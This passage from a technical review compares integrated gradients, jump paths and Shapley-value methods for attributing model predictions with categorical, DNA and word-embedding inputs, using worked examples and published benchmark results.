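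A jump path can likewise switch the whole block from red to blue at once, and the colour's attribution is then the resulting change in cost. If the switch happens at time $\tau$, this change is $3(1+\tau)$, which averages 4.5 over uniform times. As with yes/no features, independent uniform jump times give the same expected attributions as the interpolation.

The table compares the number of model calls when ten categories change and nothing else does.

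| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Casting with 50 steps | 50 gradients |
| Interpolating every column separately | 1,048,576 predictions |
| Interpolating whole blocks | 1,024 predictions |
| One random path that switches whole blocks | 11 predictions |

If continuous features also change, exact block interpolation needs up to 1,024 predictions at each point on the line. An average baseline needs more, because every category in a block can then have a positive probability. For ten DNA positions with four possible letters each, a single point needs 1,048,576 predictions, so drawing real baselines takes less computation.

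Switching whole categories also works for models that have no gradient for categories, because a jump path needs only predictions. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues call gradient attribution "undefined for categorical inputs". Like the Parkinson's disease classifier, their network looks up a learned vector for each category's integer code, so it has no gradient with respect to the code. They instead use the network's attention weights, which measure how heavily it weights each feature when it summarizes a patient. They acknowledge that these weights can be noisy for individual patients. Unlike a jump path, the weights also don't divide the difference between two predictions among the features. Gradients do exist if we write the lookup as one-hot columns multiplied by a table of vectors, so "undefined" applies to the integer codes rather than to categories in general.

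### Attributions for groups of columns

Block interpolation treats each category as one player, so if only categories change, Owen's theorem gives the Shapley value in which each block switches as a unit. Chen and colleagues call this the group Shapley value. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a "common misconception" that adding up the Shapley values of one-hot columns gives the category's value. In the paint example with $d=27$, the Shapley values of the colour columns add up to 0, while the group Shapley value of colour is 4.5.

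Users who want a number for each column can divide the group's total with the Owen value (1977), an average over orders in which one group finishes switching before the next starts. For one-hot columns, this brings back impossible inputs, because the red column may switch off before the blue one switches on. The group's total doesn't depend on those inputs, so reporting only the total is safer.

Chen and colleagues prefer the group Shapley value to IG partly because it stays the same under every invertible recoding of a group's features, not just affine ones. In a bankruptcy model that uses retained earnings and total assets, replacing retained earnings with its ratio to total assets changes IG's total for the two features from 0.58 to 0.49. Coding categories as integers causes the same kind of problem.

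Another reason is that a worse record can lower IG's attribution for the whole group. Consider a logistic model of default whose input to the logistic function is

$$-10+5x_1+10x_2-10x_3,$$

where $x_1$ counts shorter late payments and $x_2$ counts longer ones. One applicant has three of each, another has six longer ones, and both have $x_3=2$. The predicted probability is close to 1 for both. IG divides the rise from nearly 0 in proportion to the terms in the sum, so late payments get $45/25=1.8$ for the first applicant and $60/40=1.5$ for the second. The group Shapley value is about 1 for both. Chen and colleagues found a similar fall on a public credit data set. When one payment went from 30 to 60 days late, both IG and the summed Shapley values gave late payments less in total, but the Owen value didn't.

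Casting has the same weakness for categories, because changing the target to a riskier category can lower the block's share. Block interpolation avoids this weakness when only categories change.

Groups can include rows of data as well as columns. In *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021) explain why a model's predictions differ between two samples, such as this quarter's loan applicants and last quarter's. Their GroupShapley method replaces all of a group's values at once with the matching values from the other sample, so it can switch a category without creating mixtures. Their GroupIG method moves in a straight line from one sample to the other, so one-hot columns pass through mixtures.

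### Evidence from DNA models

The best evidence on one-hot inputs comes from genomics, where neural networks predict how stretches of DNA behave in a cell. Researchers want to know which DNA letters a prediction depends on, and in some cases they already know the correct answer.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, start from the geometry of the inputs. The four numbers at each position add up to 1, so the valid inputs lie on a flat surface called a simplex. Like Anders and colleagues in their defence against manipulation, they discard the part of the gradient that points straight off the surface, which they regard as noise. To do so, they subtract the average slope over the four letters at each position:

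$$G_{l,a}^{\text{corrected}} = G_{l,a} - \frac14\sum_{a'} G_{l,a'},$$

where $l$ is the position and $a$ is the letter. For the paint model, with three colours, this turns slopes of $2+c$, $5+c$ and $20+c$ into −7, −4 and 11. These are the zero-sum weights, and they don't depend on $c$.

With a valid baseline, the correction doesn't change a block's IG total, because the changes in its columns add up to zero. It matters more with an all-zero baseline, where a blue tin's colour attribution becomes −4 (the price of blue paint minus the average over the three colours) instead of $5+c$. The attributions then don't add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the target and at the all-zero baseline, so the usual completeness check doesn't apply.

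To test the correction, Majdandzic and colleagues generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters and planted motifs, short patterns that particular proteins bind to, in them. They trained four types of network to recognize sequences with the right kinds of motif, training each type 50 times from different random starting weights. They then computed attributions using plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, IG from an all-zero baseline with 20 points, and expected gradients with ten shuffled baselines. For all four methods, the correction consistently improved the similarity between the attributions and the planted motifs on several measures. Two of these measures use only the score of the letter that is present rather than a total over the block, so they are sensitive to $c$.

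They also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex. It was larger than 60° at about 5–15% of positions, larger than 45° at 10–20% and larger than 30° at 20–40%. At 60°, the noisy part accounts for three quarters of the gradient's squared length. The researchers concluded that the learned function largely aligns with the simplex, but the angles only weakly support this, because gradients pointing in random directions in four dimensions would exceed those angles at about 6%, 18% and 39% of positions.

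Larger random starting weights made the problem worse, and the linear paint model suggests why. In plain gradient descent, each training example changes the weight of its own colour and the constant by the same amount. The sum of the colour weights, minus the constant, therefore never changes, so the starting values determine $c$.

The evidence from real data is weaker because the correct attributions are unknown. For ten experiments on where proteins bind to DNA, Majdandzic and colleagues used the average gradients of 50 networks as a substitute. The correction helped most at positions with large angles. For three other kinds of model, they compared attributions by eye, using sequences chosen because they had large angles and their attributions looked clearly better after the correction. They recommend always applying the correction, since it takes one line of code and rarely made the attributions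 look worse, but they note that the improvement is sometimes slight.

Real sequences lie only at the corners of the surface, so the data don't determine the slopes along it either, and the correction doesn't remove errors in those slopes. For example, the term $d\,r\,b$ never affects a real price, but its slope in blue at a red tin is $d$. After the correction, the slope in blue still exceeds the slope in red by $d$ more than it should. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026), a review, says that gradient correction and gauge fixing can reduce the noise but doesn't claim that they eliminate it.

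In silico mutagenesis replaces each letter with each of the other three in turn and records how the prediction changes, so it needs no gradients and every input is a valid sequence. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* (2026) used it to explain predictions for 9,929 gene segments, and scored each letter against the average prediction over all four letters at that position. This is the same centring as in the gradient correction, but it uses only predictions for valid sequences.

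A sequence of length $L$ needs $3L$ predictions, or 600 for 200 letters, so researchers have looked for approximations. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, estimate the effects from the gradient at the original sequence. The estimate for a substitution is the new letter's slope minus the old letter's, so $c$ cancels but errors like $d$ remain. They found that the estimates differed from the true effects no more than the true effects differed between separate models, and that this held across architectures.

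*Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* (2023) found less consistent results. Its method, mutation-directed integrated gradients, runs IG from an RNA sequence toward a valid sequence made of a single letter, such as all G, and can stop partway. The researchers compared it with in silico mutagenesis on 412 validation sequences, where it did better than both the simple gradient estimate and IG with a baseline of 0.25 for every letter. It worked best when it stopped after only 10% or 25% of the path, depending on the network.

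The accuracy depended heavily on what the network had learned to do. One network only classified RNAs as coding for a protein or not, while another also had to output the protein sequence. The best gradient method for the second network was much less accurate than the worst one for the first. Averaging the scores by region over many sequences raised their correlation with in silico mutagenesis to above 0.99 for the first network. For the second, the correlation rose to 0.83 for coding RNAs and 0.97 for non-coding RNAs. The method took slightly more than a day to process about 52,000 sequences on a graphics processor, and the researchers estimated that in silico mutagenesis would have taken 7 to 22 times as long. They advise checking gradient-based scores against real substitutions before relying on them.

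In silico mutagenesis restores each letter before changing the next, so its scores need not add up to the difference between the model's predictions for two sequences. The attributions from a jump path do add up to that difference because the path keeps each change. If the letters are equally common, a random sequence of 200 letters differs from the target at about 150 positions, so one path takes about 151 predictions. Four such paths take about as many predictions as one full round of in silico mutagenesis.

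## Words and categories represented by embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that the model learns during training. Many networks for tabular data also learn embeddings for categories, as the Parkinson's disease classifier does for genetic values.

To explain a prediction, we run IG on the vectors. Each word moves in a straight line from a baseline vector $b$ to its own vector $e$, and its attribution is the sum over the coordinates:

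$$A = \sum_j (e_j-b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j}\,dt.$$

Almost no point on the straight line between the baseline's embedding and a word's embedding is itself the embedding of a word. For example, the midpoint between the embeddings of "good" and a blank token is a vector that the model never looked up in training.

Integrating along a line between embedding vectors is another form of casting. An embedding lookup multiplies a one-hot block by the table of vectors, so the line between two vectors corresponds to the line between their one-hot blocks. The sum of the attributions over the vector's coordinates therefore equals their sum over the block's columns.

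### Paths that pass near real words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path whose points lie close to real words. Their method, Discretized IG, multiplies the slope at each point by the step to the next one:

$$A_j = \sum_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x^k)\,\bigl(x_j^{k+1}-x_j^k\bigr).$$

They require the path to be monotone, so that each coordinate moves only toward its final value. They say this is because the sum approximates the integral only for monotone paths. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that this isn't true. With fine enough steps, the sum also converges for smooth paths that double back.

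A real word's vector will rarely satisfy the condition in every coordinate, so Sanyal and Ren choose a word and then adjust it. They build a path of $m$ points backward, from the word to the baseline:

1. List the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor.
3. Keep the anchor's coordinates that lie between the current point and the baseline. Replace each of the others with the current point's coordinate, moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline.
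4. Continue the search from the anchor, and the path from the adjusted point.

Greedy and MaxCount are two rules for choosing the anchor. Greedy takes the neighbour that the adjustment would move the least, and MaxCount takes the one with the most coordinates already in range. Suppose "good" has the vector $(1, 0.8, 0.2)$, the baseline is $(0,0,0)$ and $m=10$. The neighbour "fine", at $(0.7, 0.9, 0.1)$, has one coordinate out of range, and changing it from 0.9 to 0.72 moves the vector by 0.18. The neighbour "great", at $(1.01, 0.5, 0.22)$, has two out of range, but changing them to 0.9 and 0.18 moves the vector by 0.12. Greedy therefore picks "great" and MaxCount picks "fine".

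Sanyal and Ren tested both rules on BERT, a widely used language model, and two relatives of it, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each model classified film reviews as positive or negative on three datasets (SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes), which makes nine settings. The baseline was the padding token. They used three measures:

- *Log-odds*: the change in the log probability of the predicted class after blanking the top 20% of words (lower is better).
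- *Comprehensiveness*: the fall in its probability after deleting those words (higher is better).
- *Sufficiency*: the fall after keeping only those words (lower is better).

For DistilBERT on SST2, log-odds improved from −0.95 with IG to −1.26 with MaxCount, comprehensiveness rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and sufficiency fell from 0.28 to 0.24. Sanyal and Ren report that their method beat all the others on every measure in eight of the nine settings, with RoBERTa on IMDB as the exception. Their tables don't quite support this, because with BERT, multiplying each input by its gradient gave better sufficiency on all three datasets.

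People also ranked highlighted explanations of 50 sentences from each of two datasets. They preferred Discretized IG to IG by a clear margin, but they were judging whether the highlights seemed to justify the prediction, and a model can reach its prediction in ways people wouldn't expect.

### Why nearness to words isn't enough

Word vectors are isolated points, like the corners of a 0/1 input space, so training doesn't determine the model's gradients there. This weakens the argument for these paths, which is that gradients are more faithful near inputs the model has seen.

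For example, suppose the embeddings have a single coordinate, four words lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the output is

$$f(x)=x+\frac{\sin 2\pi x}{2\pi}.$$

At every word, the output is $x$ and the slope is 2. A path that visits only real words takes three steps of length 1, so the total attribution is 6, although the output changes by only 3. If we add the midpoints between words, where the slope is 0, the total is exactly 3. In this example, the attribution is correct only when the path includes points that are not words.

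Sanyal and Ren's results have the same tension. They measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change in output, for DistilBERT on SST2:

| Points on the path | Gap, IG | Gap, Discretized IG |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 11.0% |

Using more points makes IG more accurate but Discretized IG less accurate. Sanyal and Ren attribute the loss of accuracy to the longer path, and the adjustment rule may also contribute. A coordinate that needs adjusting at every step covers only $1/m$ of its remaining distance each time, so its final jump to the baseline hardly shrinks as points are added. Before the last step, it still has 39% of the way to go with 30 points and 37% with 300.

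Three rounds of inserting midpoints between the path's points reduced the gap from 4.9% to 1.9%, but log-odds worsened from −1.26 to −1.18. This was still better than IG's log-odds, so integration error explains only part of the improvement.

There is little direct evidence that nearness to words explains the rest. The new paths reduced the average distance to the nearest word, for instance from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT on SST2. But across the nine settings, the correlation between this distance and log-odds ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 and averaged 0.32. Each correlation was calculated from only three points, one for IG and one for each of the two versions of Discretized IG. Sanyal and Ren also tested anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. On IMDB this gave a log-odds of −0.83, compared with −0.88 for their best rule and −0.45 for IG, so most of the gain didn't depend on a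 careful choice of words.

Even when a path is made entirely of real words, the sentences along it may not make sense, because all the words in the review change at once.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's method, Sequential IG, explains each word while keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar x^i$ is the sentence $x$ with that word replaced by the mask token, which stands for a hidden word in BERT's training. The method runs ordinary IG along the straight line from $\bar x^i$ to $x$ and sums the attributions over the word's coordinates. It then divides every word's total by the same number to normalize the results.

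Because only one word moves, completeness applies to each word separately. The attributions over the word's coordinates sum to $f(x)-f(\bar x^i)$, the prediction for the full sentence minus the prediction with that word masked. We can therefore compute this difference directly, without the integral or the gradients, as with a jump path. This gives the same result as occlusion, an older method that hides one part of the input at a time and records the change in the prediction. The invalid vectors on the line don't affect the exact answer.

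Enguehard doesn't take this shortcut, and the method's main drawback is the time needed to compute the integrals. For a text of $N$ words, Sequential IG takes $N$ times as long as IG. Explaining BERT's predictions for 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days on one graphics processor. With 50 steps, a 25-word sentence needs 1,250 gradients, while the direct method needs 26 predictions. Replacing every 50 gradients with one prediction would cut the five days to less than two and a half hours.

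Another drawback is that, as with in silico mutagenesis, the attributions no longer add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the sentence and for a fully masked one. Suppose a review calls a film "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a positive prediction. Masking only one of them doesn't change the prediction, so both get zero attribution. Random jump paths from the fully masked sentence would give each word half the credit on average, but they would include sentences with most words masked, and BERT was trained with only a small share of the words masked at a time.

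Enguehard also says that Sequential IG can violate symmetry, but the counterexample fails. If two positions contain the same word and swapping them never changes the output, masking either one gives the same prediction, so the two attributions are equal.

### The baseline token

Enguehard repeated Sanyal and Ren's nine settings with two baselines, the padding token and the mask token. The table gives the average comprehensiveness.

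| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Discretized IG | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Sequential IG | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Discretized IG beat IG in all nine settings when the baseline was the padding token, but lost in all nine when it was the mask token. Changing the baseline doubled IG's score, a far larger effect than routing the path near real words. Sequential IG did well with either baseline, which makes sense because both it and comprehensiveness measure the effect of removing words.

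(The log-odds scores aren't comparable between the two baselines. Multiplying inputs by gradients uses no baseline, yet its log-odds changed too, so the test itself must have used a different token to blank out words.)

The choice of baseline also undermines the evidence for a later method. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) place equally spaced points on the straight line, find a real word near each, and adjust it as before, which keeps the path from wandering. They found median completeness gaps of 30% to 110% for Discretized IG and 15% to 31% for their method, which takes about six times as long as IG with the same number of points. They report better scores than IG and Discretized IG in almost every test. But their method starts from the mask token, while their SST2 scores for IG match those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Enguehard had already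 reached higher comprehensiveness in all six of Sinha Roy and Kundu's sentiment settings, using plain IG with a mask baseline.

The mask token isn't always the best baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) applies integrated gradients (IG) to a RoBERTa model that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. On four collections of text, the zero, average-embedding and padding-token baselines performed about equally well, and the mask token was slightly but consistently worst. Sequential IG took ten times as long as IG and was no better, except in comprehensiveness on texts of up to ten tokens.

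A vector of zeros is as arbitrary a baseline for word embeddings as the all-zeros baseline is for paint. BERT adds a position vector to each word's vector, so we can add a constant vector to every word vector and subtract it from every position vector without changing any prediction. This changes where zero lies relative to the word vectors.

Models that write text from left to right, such as GPT-2, usually have no mask token to use as a baseline. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token instead and calls it a neutral default. Its neutrality is doubtful because it marks the end of a text. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) lists the design of baseline vectors among the main challenges for gradient attribution.

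*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input and the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. A mask token can meet the second condition if the model was trained on masked inputs, but a vector halfway between a mask and a word can't.

Some inputs have a natural baseline. A microbiome model in *Beyond Attention* (2026) represents each bacterial species in a sample by adding a vector for the species to a vector for its abundance. The baseline keeps the species vector but replaces the abundance vector with the model's vector for zero abundance. The attribution then measures the effect of the species' abundance.

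### Large language models

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, tested IG on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with one to four billion parameters. They had the models predict the last word of a story passage or of an English translation from German. They then replaced the most important 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log probability of the correct word fell. IG used a zero baseline and 20 steps. It clearly beat a single gradient multiplied by the input in only one of the twelve combinations of model and task, and was clearly worse in about half. For the three-billion-parameter Llama model on stories, the log probability fell by an average of 0.69 with IG, 1.12 with the single gradient and 0.23 with random tokens.

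Integrated gradients (IG) performed best only for the larger Gemma model on translation, and it no longer did when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros. IG's baseline was also zeros, which may have helped it when zeros replaced the tokens.

They traced the problem to the start of the path, where every token's embedding is close to zero and the model receives input unlike any text. The gradients there are large and fall mostly on the first few tokens, which these models tend to attend to regardless of their content. In the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often score highest. In one example, the model completed a sentence with "liberal", and IG's high scores for early tokens obscured the decisive word, "Columbia".

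The models' architecture probably makes this worse. The models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before the first attention layer, so shrinking a vector to a tenth of its length barely changes what that layer receives but makes the gradient with respect to the vector about ten times as large.

In the experiment, Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, instead of summing the vector's coordinates as in ordinary IG. Positive and negative coordinates therefore can't cancel, and the scores needn't add up to the change in output.

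In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared more attribution methods on six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models recalled facts, completed a related word after a distracting sentence, or continued a biography. The researchers scored each method by randomly hiding parts of each token's vector, in proportion to the token's attribution. A score of zero means the method did no better than random attributions. Their own method, also called Noiser, adds limited noise to one token at a time.

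| Method | Facts | Related words | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Sequential IG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

IG again did slightly worse than a single gradient times the input. Occlusion did much better than IG on two tasks and about the same on the third. Sequential IG and occlusion would give identical rankings if they used the same replacement token, exact integration and a plain sum over coordinates, so the gap between them must come from how the software implements them. The averages for related words may also be unreliable, because eight of the ten methods tested have the same score for both Gemma models to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

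The scoring method may also exaggerate the differences. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that the test keeps more of the input when attributions are larger, which can raise a method's score even if its attributions aren't more faithful. The same objection applies to *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which reports that IG often gets low or negative scores on a test of this kind.

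Some results are more favourable to IG. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer a model's behaviour, found IG more reliable than plain gradients or gradients averaged over noisy inputs, both for language models and for models that also take images. In *DMDIntel* (2026), blanking the tokens that IG ranked highest greatly reduced accuracy at detecting hate speech. However, IG concentrated on a few toxic keywords and missed words that mattered because of their context. This weakness doesn't lower IG's score on a test that removes only the top few words.

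Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, started the IG path from the model's normal processing of a real prompt instead of an empty sentence. They gave Gemma and DeepSeek models descriptions of ethical disputes, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. They then trained a small module to edit the model's internal activations at every token so that the model's predictions would match those for the other version of the prompt. IG ran from no edits to the full edits in 16 steps.

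Ten edits were removed from each response, one at a time, and the effects were compared with IG's scores. The median rank correlation was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Using only the size of each edit gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so IG added information beyond edit size. Five of the ten edits were those with the largest scores and the rest were random, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than across all the tokens.

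## How the methods compare in experiments

Hama and colleagues tested casting by using each attribution to rank the features. If the ranking is good, switching the top features first should change the prediction quickly.

### Insertion and deletion tests

Suppose a pool adds \$30,000 to the price of a plain house, a garden adds \$20,000 and a garage adds \$10,000. The pool takes up part of the garden, so those two together add \$35,000 instead of \$50,000. The baseline is the plain house, and the target has all three features and costs \$45,000 more. The Shapley values are \$22,500 for the pool, \$12,500 for the garden and \$10,000 for the garage.

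An insertion test switches the features one at a time, starting with the largest attribution. In the Shapley order, the house is worth 0, 30, 35 and finally 45 more than the plain one. A straight line between the same endpoints passes through 0, 15, 30 and 45. The score is the total height of the curve above the line, here $15+5=20$. Hama and colleagues call this the area between the curves (ABC). If $f_j$ is the output after the first $j$ of $n$ switches,

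$$\mathrm{ABC} = \sum_{j=0}^{n} f_j - \frac{n+1}{2}\,(f_0+f_n).$$

A deletion test uses the reverse order, so a good ranking keeps the curve low. The score is the curve's total depth below the line. Here the curve's values are 0, 10, 30 and 45, so the score is 5.

The Shapley order doesn't get the highest insertion score. Adding the pool, then the garage, then the garden gives values of 0, 30, 40 and 45, and a score of 25. Once the house has a pool, the garden adds 5 and the garage adds 10. The Shapley value ranks the garden above the garage because the garden adds 20 whenever it comes before the pool. The insertion score uses only one effect per feature, measured at its place in the order, while the Shapley value averages that effect over all orders. The Shapley order does better on deletion in this example, with 5 against −5.

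This can't happen with only two features or when the model is an increasing function of a weighted sum, such as logistic regression.

Interactions also affect the score of a random order. Let $\Delta_u$ be the interaction of a group of features $u$, meaning the part of their joint effect that appears only when all of them have switched. It doesn't affect the curve until the last feature in the group switches, which tends to happen late. Hama and colleagues show that the average insertion score over all orders is

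$$\frac{n+1}{2}\sum_{|u|\ge 2}\frac{1-|u|}{1+|u|}\,\Delta_u.$$

The only interaction in the example is −15, between the pool and the garden, so a random order scores 10 on average for insertion and −10 for deletion. These two averages add up to zero in every model. We therefore need a random order as a control, and can add the insertion and deletion scores if they disagree.

### House prices in Bangalore

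The Bangalore data contain 6,207 houses, of which 1,591 have complete records. Hama and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on most of the complete records and explained its predictions for 391 held-out houses. All but two of the 38 features were binary.

They required at least 12 differences between each house and its baseline to make the attribution problem hard. They chose from the 20 nearest candidates to limit unrealistic mixtures of the two houses, and took the candidate with the most different predicted price so that there would be a large difference to explain.

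IG used casting with 500 steps, and Kernel SHAP used 120,000 samples to estimate Shapley values. DeepLIFT passes the difference from the baseline back through the network layer by layer, which is roughly IG with a single step. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of the input.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 |
| IG with casting | 0.572 | 0.422 |
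| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 |
| Gradient × input | 0.206 | 0.185 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Plain gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 |

Integrated gradients reached 91% of Kernel SHAP's insertion score and matched its deletion score. The insertion gap is about eight times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two simple gradient methods did poorly, partly because they don't use the baseline. A plain gradient doesn't show whether the switch adds a pool or removes one. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives zero to every amenity the house lacks, so Hama and colleagues replaced each 0 with −0.0001 to break the ties.

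The experiments left out multilinear interpolation and jump paths because of the computation they require. Kernel SHAP's score gives a fair idea of how interpolation would have done, because IG on the interpolated model equals the Shapley value when only binary features differ, and here at most two of the dozen or more differing features were continuous. Interpolation would therefore probably have scored close to 0.63 for insertion, a modest improvement on casting.

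### Particle collisions

Hama and colleagues ran the same test on a network that predicts invariant mass, using 2,000 of the CERN electron collisions. Two of the 16 features are charges of +1 or −1. With so few features, they could compute the Shapley values exactly from 65,536 model calls.

They chose baselines in three ways. The first took a nearby collision that differed in all 16 features and had a very different prediction, much as with the houses. The second paired collisions at random. The third used the average of every feature, which gives an impossible particle with a charge near zero.

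| Method | Nearby: insertion | Nearby: deletion | Random: insertion | Random: deletion | Average: insertion | Average: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 18.535 | 16.752 | 30.392 | 11.806 | 23.518 | 7.621 |
| IG with casting | 18.289 | 16.315 | 28.430 | 10.643 | 21.549 | 6.856 |
| DeepLIFT | 18.118 | 16.646 | 26.740 | 11.485 | 21.333 | 7.305 |
| LIME | 17.319 | 15.845 | 27.008 | 10.877 | 11.892 | 1.420 |
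| Gradient × input | 7.620 | 7.940 | 14.677 | 1.839 | 21.610 | 5.957 |
| Plain gradient | −1.310 | 0.226 | 1.707 | −5.571 | 4.803 | −4.025 |
| Random order | −0.380 | −0.268 | 3.795 | −3.797 | 4.242 | −4.323 |

IG achieved 97% to 99% of the Shapley score with nearby baselines and 90% to 94% with the other two. Gradient × input did much better with the average baseline because standardizing the features made their averages zero, so multiplying by the input was the same as multiplying by its difference from the baseline.

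As the theory predicts, the random orders' scores almost cancelled with random pairs, at 3.795 for insertion and −3.797 for deletion. With the random and average baselines, every method scored higher for insertion than for deletion. Hama and colleagues attribute this to the predicted masses, which can't fall below zero but are occasionally very large, so the curve has more room to rise above the line than to fall below it.

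This experiment is a weak test of how to handle binary features. Only two of the 16 features, the charges, are binary, and they are hardly needed to predict the mass. A formula based only on the energies and momenta gives the mass to within about 0.6% on average. If the charges barely affect the network's predictions, casting them can't do much harm.

Also, only eight of the 16 features are independent. For example, the transverse momentum must equal $\sqrt{p_x^2+p_y^2}$. Suppose one collision has $p_x=3$, $p_y=4$ and a transverse momentum of 5, while another has 6, 8 and 10. Replacing only the first collision's $p_x$ with the second's gives 6, 4 and 5, but 6 and 4 require a transverse momentum of 7.2. Such mixtures can produce strange predictions. For one random pair, the network responded so strongly to impossible inputs that the insertion score exceeded 150, about five times the average.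 Both methods correctly identified the features that caused this response, but a high score on impossible inputs is weak evidence about real collisions.

### What a ranking test can miss

ABC uses only the order of the attributions, so it can't show whether their sizes are right. In one of the two house-price models from the first section, IG gave 65 to area and 15 to the pool. In the other, it gave 85 to area and −5 to the pool. Area comes first in both, so the two sets of attributions get the same score, even though one implies that a pool lowers the price.

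The test also evaluates the model only at the two inputs and at mixtures of them, never at fractional values such as half a pool. This is appropriate for binary features, but it favours the Shapley value, which uses the same mixtures. Casting's result for the houses is more impressive given this disadvantage. The network's behaviour between 0 and 1 evidently didn't change the ranking much, though this may not hold for other networks.

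Hama and colleagues also ran a retraining test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They replaced the features that each method ranked highest with their average value if continuous, or their most common value if discrete. They then retrained the network and measured its error on held-out data, repeating this for 10% to 100% of the features. ROAR measures how much the features matter to accuracy in general, rather than to a single prediction.

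The experiment ranked features by the absolute value of their attributions, because the size of an attribution should matter here but not its sign. A ranking by signed value served as a control that should do worse, but it did nearly as well for both IG and Kernel SHAP. The error also rose almost linearly as features were removed, so removing the features ranked highest reduced accuracy about as much as removing the rest. Either both methods failed to find the features that matter for accuracy, or the network could reconstruct the missing features from the others.

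### Larger disagreements on images

The gap between IG and the Shapley value can be much larger than in these tests. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) compares the two on image classifiers, using a method that lies between them. The method puts the features in a random order, divides them into groups and moves one group at a time in a straight line from baseline to target. This gives IG when all the features are in one group and the Shapley value when each feature has its own group.

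Their first test used small pictures of clothing with 784 pixels each. As a reference, they estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 random orders. They measured error as the squared distance from the reference divided by the reference's squared length, so attributing zero to every pixel gives an error of 1. The single-group version, which estimates IG, had an error above 1.1. With eight or more groups, the error was close to zero.

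This version of the deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A lower area is better.

| Method | Clothing, small network | Photographs, ResNet50 | Photographs, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight groups | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| IG | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

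The method with eight groups needs only eight gradients per random order. For ResNet50, this took 0.23 seconds, while switching one feature at a time took almost 12 minutes.

Its advantage depended on using the same baseline for the attribution and the test. When Schut and colleagues used a black baseline to compute attributions for ResNet50 but replaced pixels with white in the test, IG scored 0.080 and the eight-group method scored 0.183.

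The gap was probably larger for images partly because the baseline was almost blank and far from any photograph, whereas the houses had nearby baselines. Images also have many more features that can interact.

Pixels can take intermediate values, so these results don't test casting directly, but the grouping would also help with yes/no inputs. In the lender's formula with the hidden term $c\,x_1(1-x_1)x_2$, casting moves $c/6$ of the attribution from the job to the guarantor. If the two features are in different groups, one stays at 0 or 1 while the other moves, and the term doesn't shift any attribution between them. With $n$ features in random groups of $m$, the two are in the same group with probability $(m-1)/(n-1)$. For 12 yes/no features in four groups of three, this is 2/11, so grouping removes 82% of the error on average.

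Feng and colleagues found smaller gaps in their simulations with continuous features. In the simulation with interactions, the true formula contained a maximum, an absolute value and a squared term, for which IG and the Shapley value differ. The differences for the trained network were not substantially larger than those for the formula itself, so most of the disagreement came from the interactions rather than from errors in training. Feng and colleagues suggest the Shapley value as the more general choice because it also works for tree-based models.

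### Benchmarks on tabular data

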